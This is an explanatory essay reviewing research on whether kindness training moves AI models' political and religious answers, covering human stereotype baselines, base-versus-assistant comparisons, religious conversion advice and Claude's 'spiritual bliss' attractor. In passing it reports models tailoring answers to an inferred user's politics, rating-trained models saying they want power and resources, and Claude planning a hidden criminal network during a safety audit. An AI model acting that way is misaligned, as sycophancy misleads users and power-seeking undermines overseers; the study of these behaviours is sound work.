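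Gervais and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to rule out other explanations. People still associated immorality more with atheists when the offence was leaving a restaurant without paying. They also thought a murderer was more likely to disbelieve in God than in evolution, horoscopes, the safety of vaccines or global warming, so they did not suspect all doubters equally. They judged that a priest who molested boys for decades was more likely to be a nonbeliever than a believer.

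These experiments concern wickedness, and a person can think atheists capable of murder without thinking believers especially kind. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a model will avoid presenting itself as an atheist than that it will present itself as devout. It is also uncertain how much of this intuition a model learns. Gervais and colleagues note that direct polls in highly secular countries do not find the same prejudice, and people who would deny a suspicion in a poll may also leave it out of what they write.

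### Whether religious people help more

Religious people describe themselves as more helpful, but the difference is smaller when researchers measure their behaviour directly. *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) pooled 237 samples with 811,663 participants. Religiosity correlated at 0.15 with self-reported helpfulness and at 0.06 with directly measured behaviour. By the formula above, a person in the more religious half has a 55% chance of being in the more helpful half when helpfulness is self-reported, and a 52% chance when it is measured directly.

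The psychologist Luke Galen had already questioned the self-reports in a 2012 critique. According to Patheos' *Does religious belief make you a better person?*, Galen also pointed out that religious people give more to charity, but mostly to religious organisations. Religious people might be nicer mainly to people like themselves.

One reply, *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality* (2012), accepts ten of Galen's points but asks why giving within one's own group should not count as helping. It also asks whether a congregation's norms and social support are part of religion rather than a rival explanation for helping. Another reply argues that religious people's helpfulness appears in controlled experiments and long-term life decisions, and that favouritism towards their own group cannot explain all of it.

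Some of the disagreement is about whether religion includes the congregation. If it does, religion can make people more helpful even though belief in God does little by itself. Norenzayan and Shariff (2008), in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality*, concluded from experiments that religious people help more mainly when their reputation is at stake. But reminders of religion also reduced cheating and increased generosity between anonymous strangers.

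Kelly and colleagues leave open whether religious people overstate their helpfulness or laboratory tests miss much of it. For a language model, the self-reports may matter more than the behaviour, because a model can learn from religious people's written accounts of their own charity whether or not those accounts are accurate.

Religion is more closely linked to rules than to care. Saroglou and Craninx reviewed research on religion and moral values, including a meta-analysis of 45 studies, in *Religious moral righteousness over care*. Religious people endorsed social order, self-control and purity more strongly than care for others. Training a model to follow strict principles might therefore make it more religious than training it to be compassionate would.

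None of this evidence is specific to Buddhism, the religion that Astral Codex Ten conjectured a kind model might adopt. The experiments by Gervais and colleagues compared atheists with believers in general. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, Americans rated their feelings towards Buddhists at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, above atheists at 50 but below Jews at 67 and Catholics at 66. A stereotype of the gentle Buddhist may well be common in books and films, but these ratings are weak evidence for it because they measure how much people like each group, not how kind they think its members are.

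### Women and warmth

The social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people judge groups mainly on warmth and competence. In this theory, the stereotype content model, people see a group as warm if it does not compete with them and as competent if it has high status. They rate many groups high on one and low on the other. Americans, for example, saw housewives as warm but not very competent, and career women as the reverse.

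Under this model, training an assistant to be kind may evoke different human stereotypes than training it to be both kind and skilled. An assistant trained only to be gentle might resemble the stereotype of a housewife. But developers also train assistants to write code and solve equations, and Americans have tended to attribute the combination of competence and warmth to the middle class and to Christians.

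The belief that women are warmer than men has grown stronger. In 2020, Alice Eagly and colleagues combined 16 American opinion polls taken between 1946 and 2018, with about 30,000 respondents. The polls asked whether traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Over the period, respondents became more likely to attribute communal traits, such as being affectionate, to women. Men's perceived advantage in traits such as ambition did not change. Respondents also became more likely to say that the sexes are equally intelligent and competent. A kind and competent assistant would therefore fit a female stereotype better today than in 1946.

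Women describe themselves as more compassionate and polite than men do. But when Eagly and Maureen Crowley pooled experiments on helping in 1986, they found that men helped more on average. Most of the experiments involved brief encounters with strangers, where helping could be risky or require boldness, so they are weak evidence about caring for a child or a sick friend.

Gender and party also overlap. *Rethinking Compassion*, a paper on the difference between men's and women's party support, notes that in 1964 American women began to vote Democratic in greater numbers than men. Voters have similar expectations of female and Democratic politicians. In experiments, empathetic language helped female candidates more than male ones, and its absence hurt them more. The same was true of Democrats compared with Republicans. If kindness training makes a model answer more like a woman, that alone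 could move its politics left. An experimenter would have to measure both the gender and the politics of the model's answers to find out.

### Human baselines for a model

A model that reproduced the real differences between people would shift by only a few percentage points. A larger shift could come from a stereotype or from a model's tendency to turn a slight majority into a uniform answer, so size alone cannot identify the cause. Researchers can narrow it down by giving a base model the questionnaire that Graham, Nosek and Haidt used. If the model averaged near 2.46 on the harm questions when answering as a typical conservative, it would have learned the stereotype, while an average near 3.43 would match what conservatives in that sample said about themselves.

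| Attribute | Difference found among people | What people tend to believe | Prediction for a model trained to be kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, through compassion | Liberals are slightly more concerned with care; the parties do not consistently differ in self-rated compassion | Liberals are much more compassionate | Moves left, especially if the kindness is towards strangers |
| Politics, through politeness | Conservatives are more polite, partly because questionnaires count respect for authority | Conservatives care much more about authority and tradition | Moves right if training also rewards manners and deference |
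| Belief in God | Believers report more helping; the difference in observed behaviour is very small | Immoral acts fit atheists better than believers | Moves away from atheism, with weaker grounds for expecting devoutness |
| Buddhism | No reliable baseline | Americans like Buddhists more than atheists but less than Jews or Catholics | No clear prediction |
| Gender | Women describe themselves as more compassionate; men helped strangers more in older experiments | Women are warmer, and more people think so than in 1946 | Answers more like a woman |

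## Political and religious answers before and after assistant training

Researchers can look for carried-over opinions by putting the same questions to a base model and to the assistant that a company built from it. If $s$ is a model's average score on a political or religious scale, they measure

$$\Delta = s(\text{assistant}) - s(\text{base model})$$

Assistant training teaches the model to answer questions, be polite and refuse some requests, and it includes thousands of example answers, a few of them about politics. All of this affects $\Delta$, so a shift to the left doesn't show that training the model to be kind caused the shift. The comparison is better at ruling that explanation out, because if the base model already leans as far left as the assistant, training it to be kind did not cause the lean.

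Outsiders can compare a model's answers before and after assistant training only when the company publishes both versions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base versions of their leading assistants, so most of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

### The 2022 evaluation

Anthropic ran an early comparison on its own models in 2022, with the data company Surge AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. The researchers wanted large sets of questions on many outlooks, so they had a language model write them. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, a prompt might ask for a hundred statements that a communist would agree with. The researchers checked the statements and then asked the models being tested whether they agreed with each one.

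The researchers tested seven model sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with different amounts of training on human ratings. The raters rewarded helpfulness, which here included honesty. The researchers left out the usual training for harmlessness, perhaps to see what training for helpfulness does by itself.

Training made the models agree more with almost all statements, whether liberal or conservative, Christian or atheist, except for a few of the most offensive opinions. Some increases were larger than others, and the blog reports net shifts to the left, towards Eastern rather than Abrahamic religions, towards virtue ethics rather than utilitarianism, and "maybe" towards religion rather than atheism. Larger models mostly changed faster during training, but this result is less certain because the blog took it from a chart that seemed to have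 the wrong caption.

Astral Codex Ten attributes these answers to stereotypes the models had learned, in which Christians are nicer than atheists and Buddhists are nicer still. Research on people is consistent with the part about atheists but offers no good baseline for Buddhists.

The blog uses the same idea to explain why models with more training on ratings were more likely to answer that they wanted greater abilities and more influence on the world. A Buddhist who volunteers at a soup kitchen might also say yes to changing the world, and a helpful person might agree to run for mayor of a small town if the residents wanted it. By the blog's own account, this idea less easily explains why the models also answered that they wanted power and resources.

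Sycophancy is a rival explanation for why agreement rose almost everywhere. A sycophantic model may agree with whatever statement an unknown questioner shows it. Researchers could test for this by adding reversed statements. If a model agreed both that there is a God and that there is no God, its answers would be evidence only of a tendency to agree.

Researchers could also tell the model who is asking. If the model is answering as a Buddhist-like character, its answers should still lean Buddhist when the user is a Baptist. If it is being sycophantic, they should move towards the user's religion. In Anthropic's political version of this test, training on ratings barely changed how much models sided with the user. Sycophancy therefore cannot easily explain a shift that training produced, unless training changed the model's guess about who an anonymous user is.

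More recent work confirms that assistant training affects answers about Christianity. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, used the fact that each layer of a language model adds something to the model's internal state. They split what an assistant's layer adds into the part that the base model's layer would have added and the remainder, which comes from assistant training, and multiplied the remainder by a number $\alpha$:

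$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\text{base}_l(x_l)+\alpha\,\text{training}_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the internal state at layer $l$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary assistant, and a higher value exaggerates the effect of its training. The researchers asked 1,000 of the yes-or-no questions about Christianity from Anthropic's evaluation. In most models they tested, agreement rose gradually with $\alpha$. In Llama 2 13B, it rose by 24% when they increased $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.25.

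Nuti and colleagues conclude that the data used for assistant training strongly represented Christian beliefs. But they would see the same result if the model had learned to be nice and taken on Christian beliefs as a side effect, or if assistant training had made the model say yes more often.

### Base models near the centre, assistants on the left

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, measured political leanings in a way that a model's habit of agreeing cannot distort. They took 89 statements from the academic World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. For each statement, GPT-4 wrote a rewording and a version expressing the opposite politics. They combined each of these three wordings with ten ways of asking for a response, which gave 30 versions of every statement. Eleven models answered each version three times, producing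 88,110 responses.

Let $B_{left}$ be the share of left-wing statements that a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and let $B_{right}$ be the same for right-wing statements. The model's lean is

$$\frac{B_{right}-B_{left}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything has a value of 1 for both terms, so its lean is 0.

The base models of the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families all scored around zero, and the assistants in all three families scored further left. No model was clearly right-wing, and Faulborn and colleagues considered none extreme. GPT-3.5 leaned well to the left, but the newer GPT-4 was close to the centre, which is evidence against Hagendorff's claim that a left lean is inevitable.

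Model size made little difference among the open assistants, but *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties.

A score between −1 and 1 is hard to compare with people's politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed models on the same scale as American voters. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people, and used a standard statistical method to find the single dimension that best captured how people's answers varied together. They then repeated the analysis with the 2024 edition. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

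The researchers then gave the questions to the base and assistant versions of three models. They ran each version five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" listed first, and used its most common answer to each question. All three assistants were further left than their base models.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
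| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The base models scored within about a point of voters who favoured neither party. The exception was Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. The assistants all scored close to strong Democrats, at around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53.

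Qwen shifted by 3.4 points, nearly half the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The link between compassion and liberal politics in humans is far too weak to produce a shift that large.

The assistants' answers were also more consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is

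$$v=4p(1-p)$$

The median voter's answers had a variance of about 0.79, which means that roughly 73% of them were on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 81% on one side. The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, while the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans. The persona argument predicts this, since a character with recognisable politics would give answers that fit together. Political examples in the training data could also make the answers more consistent.

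The same paper describes 43 models as appearing moderate overall, which seems to contradict these results. Part of the explanation is that the models were compared with different groups. When the models voted on 1,221 bills from Congress, most landed between the two parties. On Supreme Court cases, most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, partly because the court decides many cases almost unanimously. On the voter survey, every model fell on the Democratic side.

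Averages also hide strong positions that offset each other. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, so its average was more moderate than its answers on any of those subjects. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's. A model can therefore hold some conservative positions and still average close to strong Democrats.

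### Whether a score near zero means a moderate model

A base model that scores near zero might hold moderate opinions, or it might not be answering the questions at all. Suppose a model responds to the content of a question with probability $q$ and otherwise picks an answer at random. Random answers average out to zero, so

$$\text{measured lean}=q\times\text{underlying lean}$$

If the underlying lean is −0.5 and $q$ is 0.2, the base model scores −0.1. If assistant training raises $q$ to 0.9 without changing the lean, the assistant scores −0.45. Researchers would then see a shift to the left, although the model has only learned to answer questions.

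Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, similarly warn that their smallest models' near-central scores on the Political Compass may reflect a weak response to the questions. They tested eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. When they averaged over different orders of the answer options, random guessing gave a score at the exact centre.

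Base models give erratic answers. In the study by Faulborn and colleagues, the base version of a small Llama model leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option.

The three base models kept in the study usually gave the same answer when the options swapped places. This rules out a preference for the first option, but a model that answered "Support" to everything would also pass this test. Such a model could score near the centre too, because supporting some policies is liberal and supporting others is conservative.

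Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to make the comparison fairer by giving base models a pattern to continue. They used the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters choose candidates. Each prompt showed one politician's answers to 60 questions, and the model predicted that politician's answer to another question. The researchers defined bias as the model's average probability of a "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes.

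Across seven statements about values, the average size of the bias in Llama 3.1 70B was 9.2 percentage points before assistant training and 9.4 after it. In the 8B version, it rose from 12.8 to 28.7. Not all of the changes were to the left. After training, the 70B model overestimated agreement with a statement about the free market slightly more than before. But on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, it went from overestimating agreement by 21 points to underestimating it by 26.5.

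This test also has weaknesses. Someone who always guessed the majority's answer would have been right 62% of the time, while the base version of Llama 70B was right only 55%. The base version of OLMo 7B answered "no" to everything. An assistant predicting a politician's answer may also set its own opinions aside, so the test could miss a lean that would appear in a normal conversation.

A base model can also score near the centre because it writes as many different partisans, whose views average out. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", and the base model continued in the voice of the foundation, a conservative think tank. It also used "we" when completing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, which liberals tend to favour. The assistant version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. If the Assistant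 is one character chosen from many, training could move the average a long way without teaching the model any new political ideas.

Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in the base version of OLMo 3 by putting each political statement to it 2,160 times, using 72 wordings and collecting 30 answers to each. Even with that many answers, the base model had no statistically significant position on two of eight policy issues. Assistant training therefore seems to have made an existing lean in OLMo 3 stronger or easier to detect. For Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5, the available results don't show whether the lean really changed direction or the base model just answered poorly.

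### Which stage of training moves the answers

Researchers can learn more by testing a model repeatedly during assistant training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o rated how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. In a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 92% of the time.

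The example answers had a large effect early in training. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model. The WildChat copy's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The Alpaca copy's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

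The datasets had the same tendencies. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Their creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no political aim. The copy trained on WildChat probably picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5, an older assistant that often avoided taking sides.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on human or AI preferences. One dataset, HH-RLHF, contains comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so training on it is fairly close to training a model to be nice. This training barely changed one Llama model's positions on abortion, which counts against the idea that rewarding nice answers always brings large political changes. However, the experiment used small models that had already learned a position from the example answers.

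With another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27 under one training method, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues nevertheless describe the changes with UltraFeedback as minimal.

The researchers think that preference training usually has little effect on values because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone and style, and rarely in the values they express. To test this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides on 9,453 prompts. When the preferred answers supported immigration, direct preference optimization raised a Llama model's support for it by 0.53. A method using a separate reward model left the model's support unchanged, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

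Ceron and colleagues report that the example answers in OLMo 3's assistant training expressed significantly stronger positions than the text-prediction data on five of eight policy issues, including migration and the environment. The preference data did so on three, so both stages could have strengthened the model's lean.

A preference for harmless answers can appear later in training than a political lean. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that in OLMo 3.1 32B this preference stayed flat during training on example answers and jumped during training on preference data. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same stages but never acquired the preference. Its preference data compared strong reasoning with weak reasoning, while the other model's data compared replies in conversations. The content of the comparisons therefore seems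 to have mattered more than the training method.

The smaller OLMo 3 model, by contrast, already leaned left before any assistant training. If the two models developed the same way, harmlessness training may have strengthened the lean but cannot have created it. Nobody has yet shown this in a single model.

Biases can also keep growing in the last stages of training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in OLMo 3 7B generally, not political bias specifically. The overall bias measure roughly doubled during training on example answers, to 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after training on problems with checkable answers. A political comparison that stops after training on example answers could miss later changes.

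### Forced choices and refusals

Tests that make a model agree or disagree may produce some of the left lean, as Tam suggests, but they can't explain all of it. Faulborn and colleagues found a left lean even though nine of their ten prompts allowed free answers. The request itself may also matter, since they asked models to respond to political statements, which invites an opinion more directly than Tam's unfinished sentences do.

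Refusals can hide or exaggerate a model's political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues usually told models to pretend to be American voters. When they asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead, several declined to take a position. The models that still answered mostly gave answers similar to their answers as voters, with an agreement score above 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If researchers leave out refusals, they measure opinions only on the questions a model answers. If a company trained an assistant to refuse more political questions, its lean would seem to shrink even if its remaining opinions stayed the same.

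The wording of a test's statements can change whether a model looks left-wing or right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who are able to work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Many people would agree with both statements, so the result of a short test can depend on which one it includes.

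Assistants also look more left-wing on general principles than on specific laws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared their answers to Smartvote's questions with their votes on bills from Swiss referendums, and found the votes closer to the centre. This may be because assistants become cautious when a proposal's drawbacks are stated. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that rejects more proposals of all kinds will look less left-wing. Grok and Mistral fitted this pattern, rejecting left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates.

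### Who the model thinks is asking

If sycophancy explains why assistants steadily lean left, they must treat an anonymous user as probably liberal. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found evidence that they do. The study tested six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that strongly divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the user, the assistants answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions.

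When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. The researchers also asked the assistants which answer the user wanted to hear. Even with no information about the user, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely user, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

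An assistant that favours a liberal answer might, for that reason alone, say that the user wants one. The sentence about the user was also ambiguous, because a model could take its opening, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. But Törnberg and Schimmel found a smaller version of the same pattern when the user claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, and that wording is harder to misread.

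These results make sycophancy a more plausible explanation for the political lean of finished assistants. They don't show that assistant training caused it, because the study did not include base models. Researchers could repeat the study with the base and assistant versions of an open model. If the assistant predicted a liberal user and the base model didn't, part of the measured shift to the left would come from that change in prediction.

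### Questionnaires and everyday answers

Even a reliable questionnaire score may be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves in ordinary use. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the values and personality traits of eight open models, both with standard questionnaires and by calculating how likely each model was to write particular replies to 104 real requests, such as those for advice about a personal dilemma. They knew which values and traits each reply expressed because 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking.

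The researchers ranked each model's values and traits from strongest to weakest and compared the rankings. Two questionnaires about the same values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The questionnaires' correlation with the everyday replies was only about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for personality traits. People's questionnaire scores, however, helped predict which replies they identified with.

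One reason for the mismatch is that questionnaire statements make it obvious what they measure, so a model can identify the trait and give the socially desirable answer. When Song and colleagues rewrote the statements to make the traits less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Telling a model to play someone from a particular demographic group changed its questionnaire answers in the expected way but not its everyday replies. The study used prewritten replies and did not measure politics or religion, so the mismatch could be smaller for those topics.

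The outlook behind each statement in Anthropic's 2022 evaluation is especially obvious, because a model wrote each set of statements to express a particular one. An assistant could agree with more Buddhist statements than its base model does and still give a grieving user the same advice as the base model would.

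## Religion in finished assistants

People ask assistants for advice about changing religion, and about grief, guilt and marriage, where a religious friend might mention prayer. The assistant has to decide what to recommend, so its replies reveal more than its agreement with an obviously Buddhist or Christian statement would. Two studies from May 2026 tested current assistants on such questions.

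### Advice on changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 assistants about moves between 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. The assistants came from eight model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In each question, an imaginary user had belonged to one group all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the assistant's thoughts. The questions covered all 182 ordered pairs of identities, so every assistant answered both a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism.

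GPT-5.4 rated each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated a sample of 28 replies, and GPT-5.4 came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. For each religion $r$, the researchers took the average rating for joining it, $J_r$, and the average rating for leaving it, $L_r$, and calculated

$$\Delta_r = J_r - L_r$$

A positive value means that the assistants favour the religion. The subtraction removes any general tendency to encourage whatever the user proposes, because that tendency raises both averages equally. Most of the assistants generally encouraged conversions, but the Claude models generally discouraged them, which the subtraction also corrects for.

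All 20 assistants favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. Averaged over the assistants, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism ranked highest, and the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism ranked lowest. For nine of the 14 identities, the assistants did not broadly agree on whether to favour joining or leaving.

| Compared with Catholicism | Odds of encouraging the user to join | Odds of encouraging the user to leave |
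|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 67% lower | 58% higher |
| Atheism | 17% lower | 103% higher |

Atheism's low rank only loosely fits the human stereotype that atheists are less moral. An assistant that distrusted atheists would be expected to discourage people from becoming atheists. On average, these assistants supported users who wanted to become atheists, though they gave even more support to users who wanted to leave atheism.

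A link between kindness and devoutness does not easily explain the result for the Jehovah's Witnesses, who are very devout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that the organisation had "serious documented problems" and that former members reported great psychological strain from leaving. An assistant that cares about the user's welfare could give that warning without holding any stereotype about who is kind. Israelsen and colleagues point out that religions differ in how much they demand and how readily they accept new members, so unequal treatment is not always bias.

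General popularity explains only part of the ranking. Americans feel as warm towards Jews as towards Catholics, and warmer towards both than towards atheists, but the assistants supported joining and leaving Judaism about equally.

Astral Codex Ten expected a kind model to adopt Buddhism. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the religion, but GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it. All six models are trained to be helpful, so if their training text strongly linked helpfulness with Buddhism, more of them should have favoured it.

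Israelsen and colleagues call these preferences strong, but their measure for individual models can exaggerate them. The score has the sign of $J_r - L_r$, the average rating for joining a religion minus the average rating for leaving it. Its size is the sum of the two ratings' distances from the midpoint of 4. If a cautious model averages 2.9 for joining Buddhism and 2.8 for leaving it, its score is 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3 in favour of Buddhism, although it rates the two moves almost identically. This exaggeration matters most for Claude, which was cautious about conversions in general.

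In a smaller test with three models and four identities, the researchers varied how certain the user was, how attached the user was to the old faith and whether the family approved. The ratings moved a little, but the order of the religions stayed roughly the same.

The researchers suppose that assistant training is crucial, because the models differed more than they would expect from text alone. Differences in how models treated particular religions accounted for 21% of the variation in ratings, and how encouraging they were overall accounted for another 15%. However, companies also train their base models on different text, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on different language models kept different values even after training on identical ratings. The conversion study included no base models. Meta has published the base versions of two models in the study, Llama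 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, so researchers could try comparing those two before and after assistant training.

### Everyday questions

Many of the same researchers also studied how often assistants mention religion when the user does not. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about everyday life and ethics, such as how to practise forgiveness, how to save a marriage after infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from religious groups and universities.

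Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer 1 if it mentioned any religious idea, practice or leader, even in passing, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

For comparison, 1,125 Americans each rated how much they would expect answers to ten questions to mention religion. The average was around 3 on a five-point scale, or "maybe". Even nonreligious people gave moderate ratings. For a question about what to do after a year of many mistakes, the human score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63, compared with 0.04 for the models.

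The benchmark exaggerates this gap because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people". Someone who expects a neighbour to mention God may not expect or want an assistant to. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?", which an assistant can answer well without mentioning religion.

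The judge may also have missed some religious references. GPT-5.4's answer to the question about mistakes scored 0 even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among other people. The judge's instructions gave prayer, repentance and the study of holy texts as examples of religious practice, but not meditation. In the researchers' informal trials, assistants suggested meditation but not prayer.

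Across all 343 questions, the assistants' scores for mentioning religion correlated only weakly (0.257) with how much people expected them to mention it. This comparison doesn't depend on the selection because it uses every question.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of where religion does appear. Its results section reports more mentions in answers about grief and happiness, and fewer in answers about personal ethics and the meaning of life. Its abstract and discussion report nearly the opposite, with the most mentions in answers about death, truth and the foundations of morality, and few in answers about grief, love and emotional struggles. The discussion uses different category names, so it may describe the original 343 questions. The paper's conclusion that assistants treat religion as philosophy and not as practical help is therefore uncertain.

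Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. They therefore suspect that assistants leave religion out of their answers because of safety policies and training that favours secular, therapeutic or procedural advice, not because anyone chose to exclude it. If so, the omission need not come from a stereotype about kind people.

### Whether one character gives both kinds of answer

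An assistant can favour some faiths when asked about them and still leave religion out otherwise. A hospital counsellor might never mention God to a grieving patient, yet talk warmly about Catholicism with someone who wants to convert. The same counsellor might suggest meditation, support a patient who is losing their faith, and warn against a group that cuts off former members. Most of the results fit this kind of secular but spiritually open professional.

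Finished assistants don't closely fit the stereotype of a devout helper. Astral Codex Ten predicted that a model trained to be helpful would respond more positively to Christian content and might even claim to be Christian if a user pressed it. Anthropic's 2022 models did agree with more religious statements after training on ratings. But an assistant that took on a Christian character because it associated Christians with kindness would probably mention prayer to a widow more often than finished assistants do. The role of a professional adviser seems to shape their behavior here more than the trait of kindness does.

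The professional character does not explain why all 20 assistants favour Catholicism, or why GPT and Gemini disagree about Buddhism. Grok 4.20 stood out in both studies, and its results show that a model can talk about religion readily without favouring belief. It mentioned religion in everyday answers more than the other models did, but favoured atheism and agnosticism in the conversion study.

The assistants' secular manner could also come from the text used in pretraining. Advice columns and health websites probably mention religion less often than friends do, and a base model continuing such a page would leave it out too. Neither study can separate this explanation from an effect of assistant training. Researchers could test it by giving a base model the opening of an advice column that contains one of the 150 questions and counting how often its reply mentions religion.

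### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Claude Opus 4 became far more spiritual when it talked to a copy of itself instead of helping a user. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model, a long report on its abilities and behaviour, describes experiments in which researchers connected two copies and let them talk about whatever they liked. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they often included Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

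In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "love" in 95%. The Om symbol, which is sacred in several Indian religions, appeared in 32%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state because conversations tended towards it from many starting points. Anthropic says it emerged without intentional training. The copies often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings, so their spirituality is compatible with the secular outlook of the everyday answers.

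The state also appeared when the model had a task. In automated safety tests, some of which assigned harmful roles, Claude reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one conversation, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended by writing short lines of verse and "Tathagata", a title of the Buddha.

Joyful exchanges about consciousness were rare in normal use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an earlier version of Opus 4, and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. About 70 of those belonged to a group of such exchanges. Other groups may have included similar conversations, but the total was probably still small.

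### How a small bias could grow

Astral Codex Ten explains the bliss by comparing it with an experiment on images. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce its own copy, and so on hundreds of times, the results were usually grotesque caricatures of black people. The blog suggests that the model had a slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one picture, and that each copy added a little more. It suggests that Claude similarly has a slight bias towards the interests of a hippie. This bias has no visible effect on an answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds up when two instances of Claude talk with nothing else to discuss.

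A simple formula shows how this could work. Let $s_t$ be how spiritual the conversation is after $t$ turns, $b$ the small amount that Claude adds each time, and $a$ how strongly each message carries on the tone of the last one. Then

$$s_{t+1}=a\,s_t+b$$

and, if the conversation starts at zero and $a$ is not exactly 1,

$$s_t=b\,\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}$$

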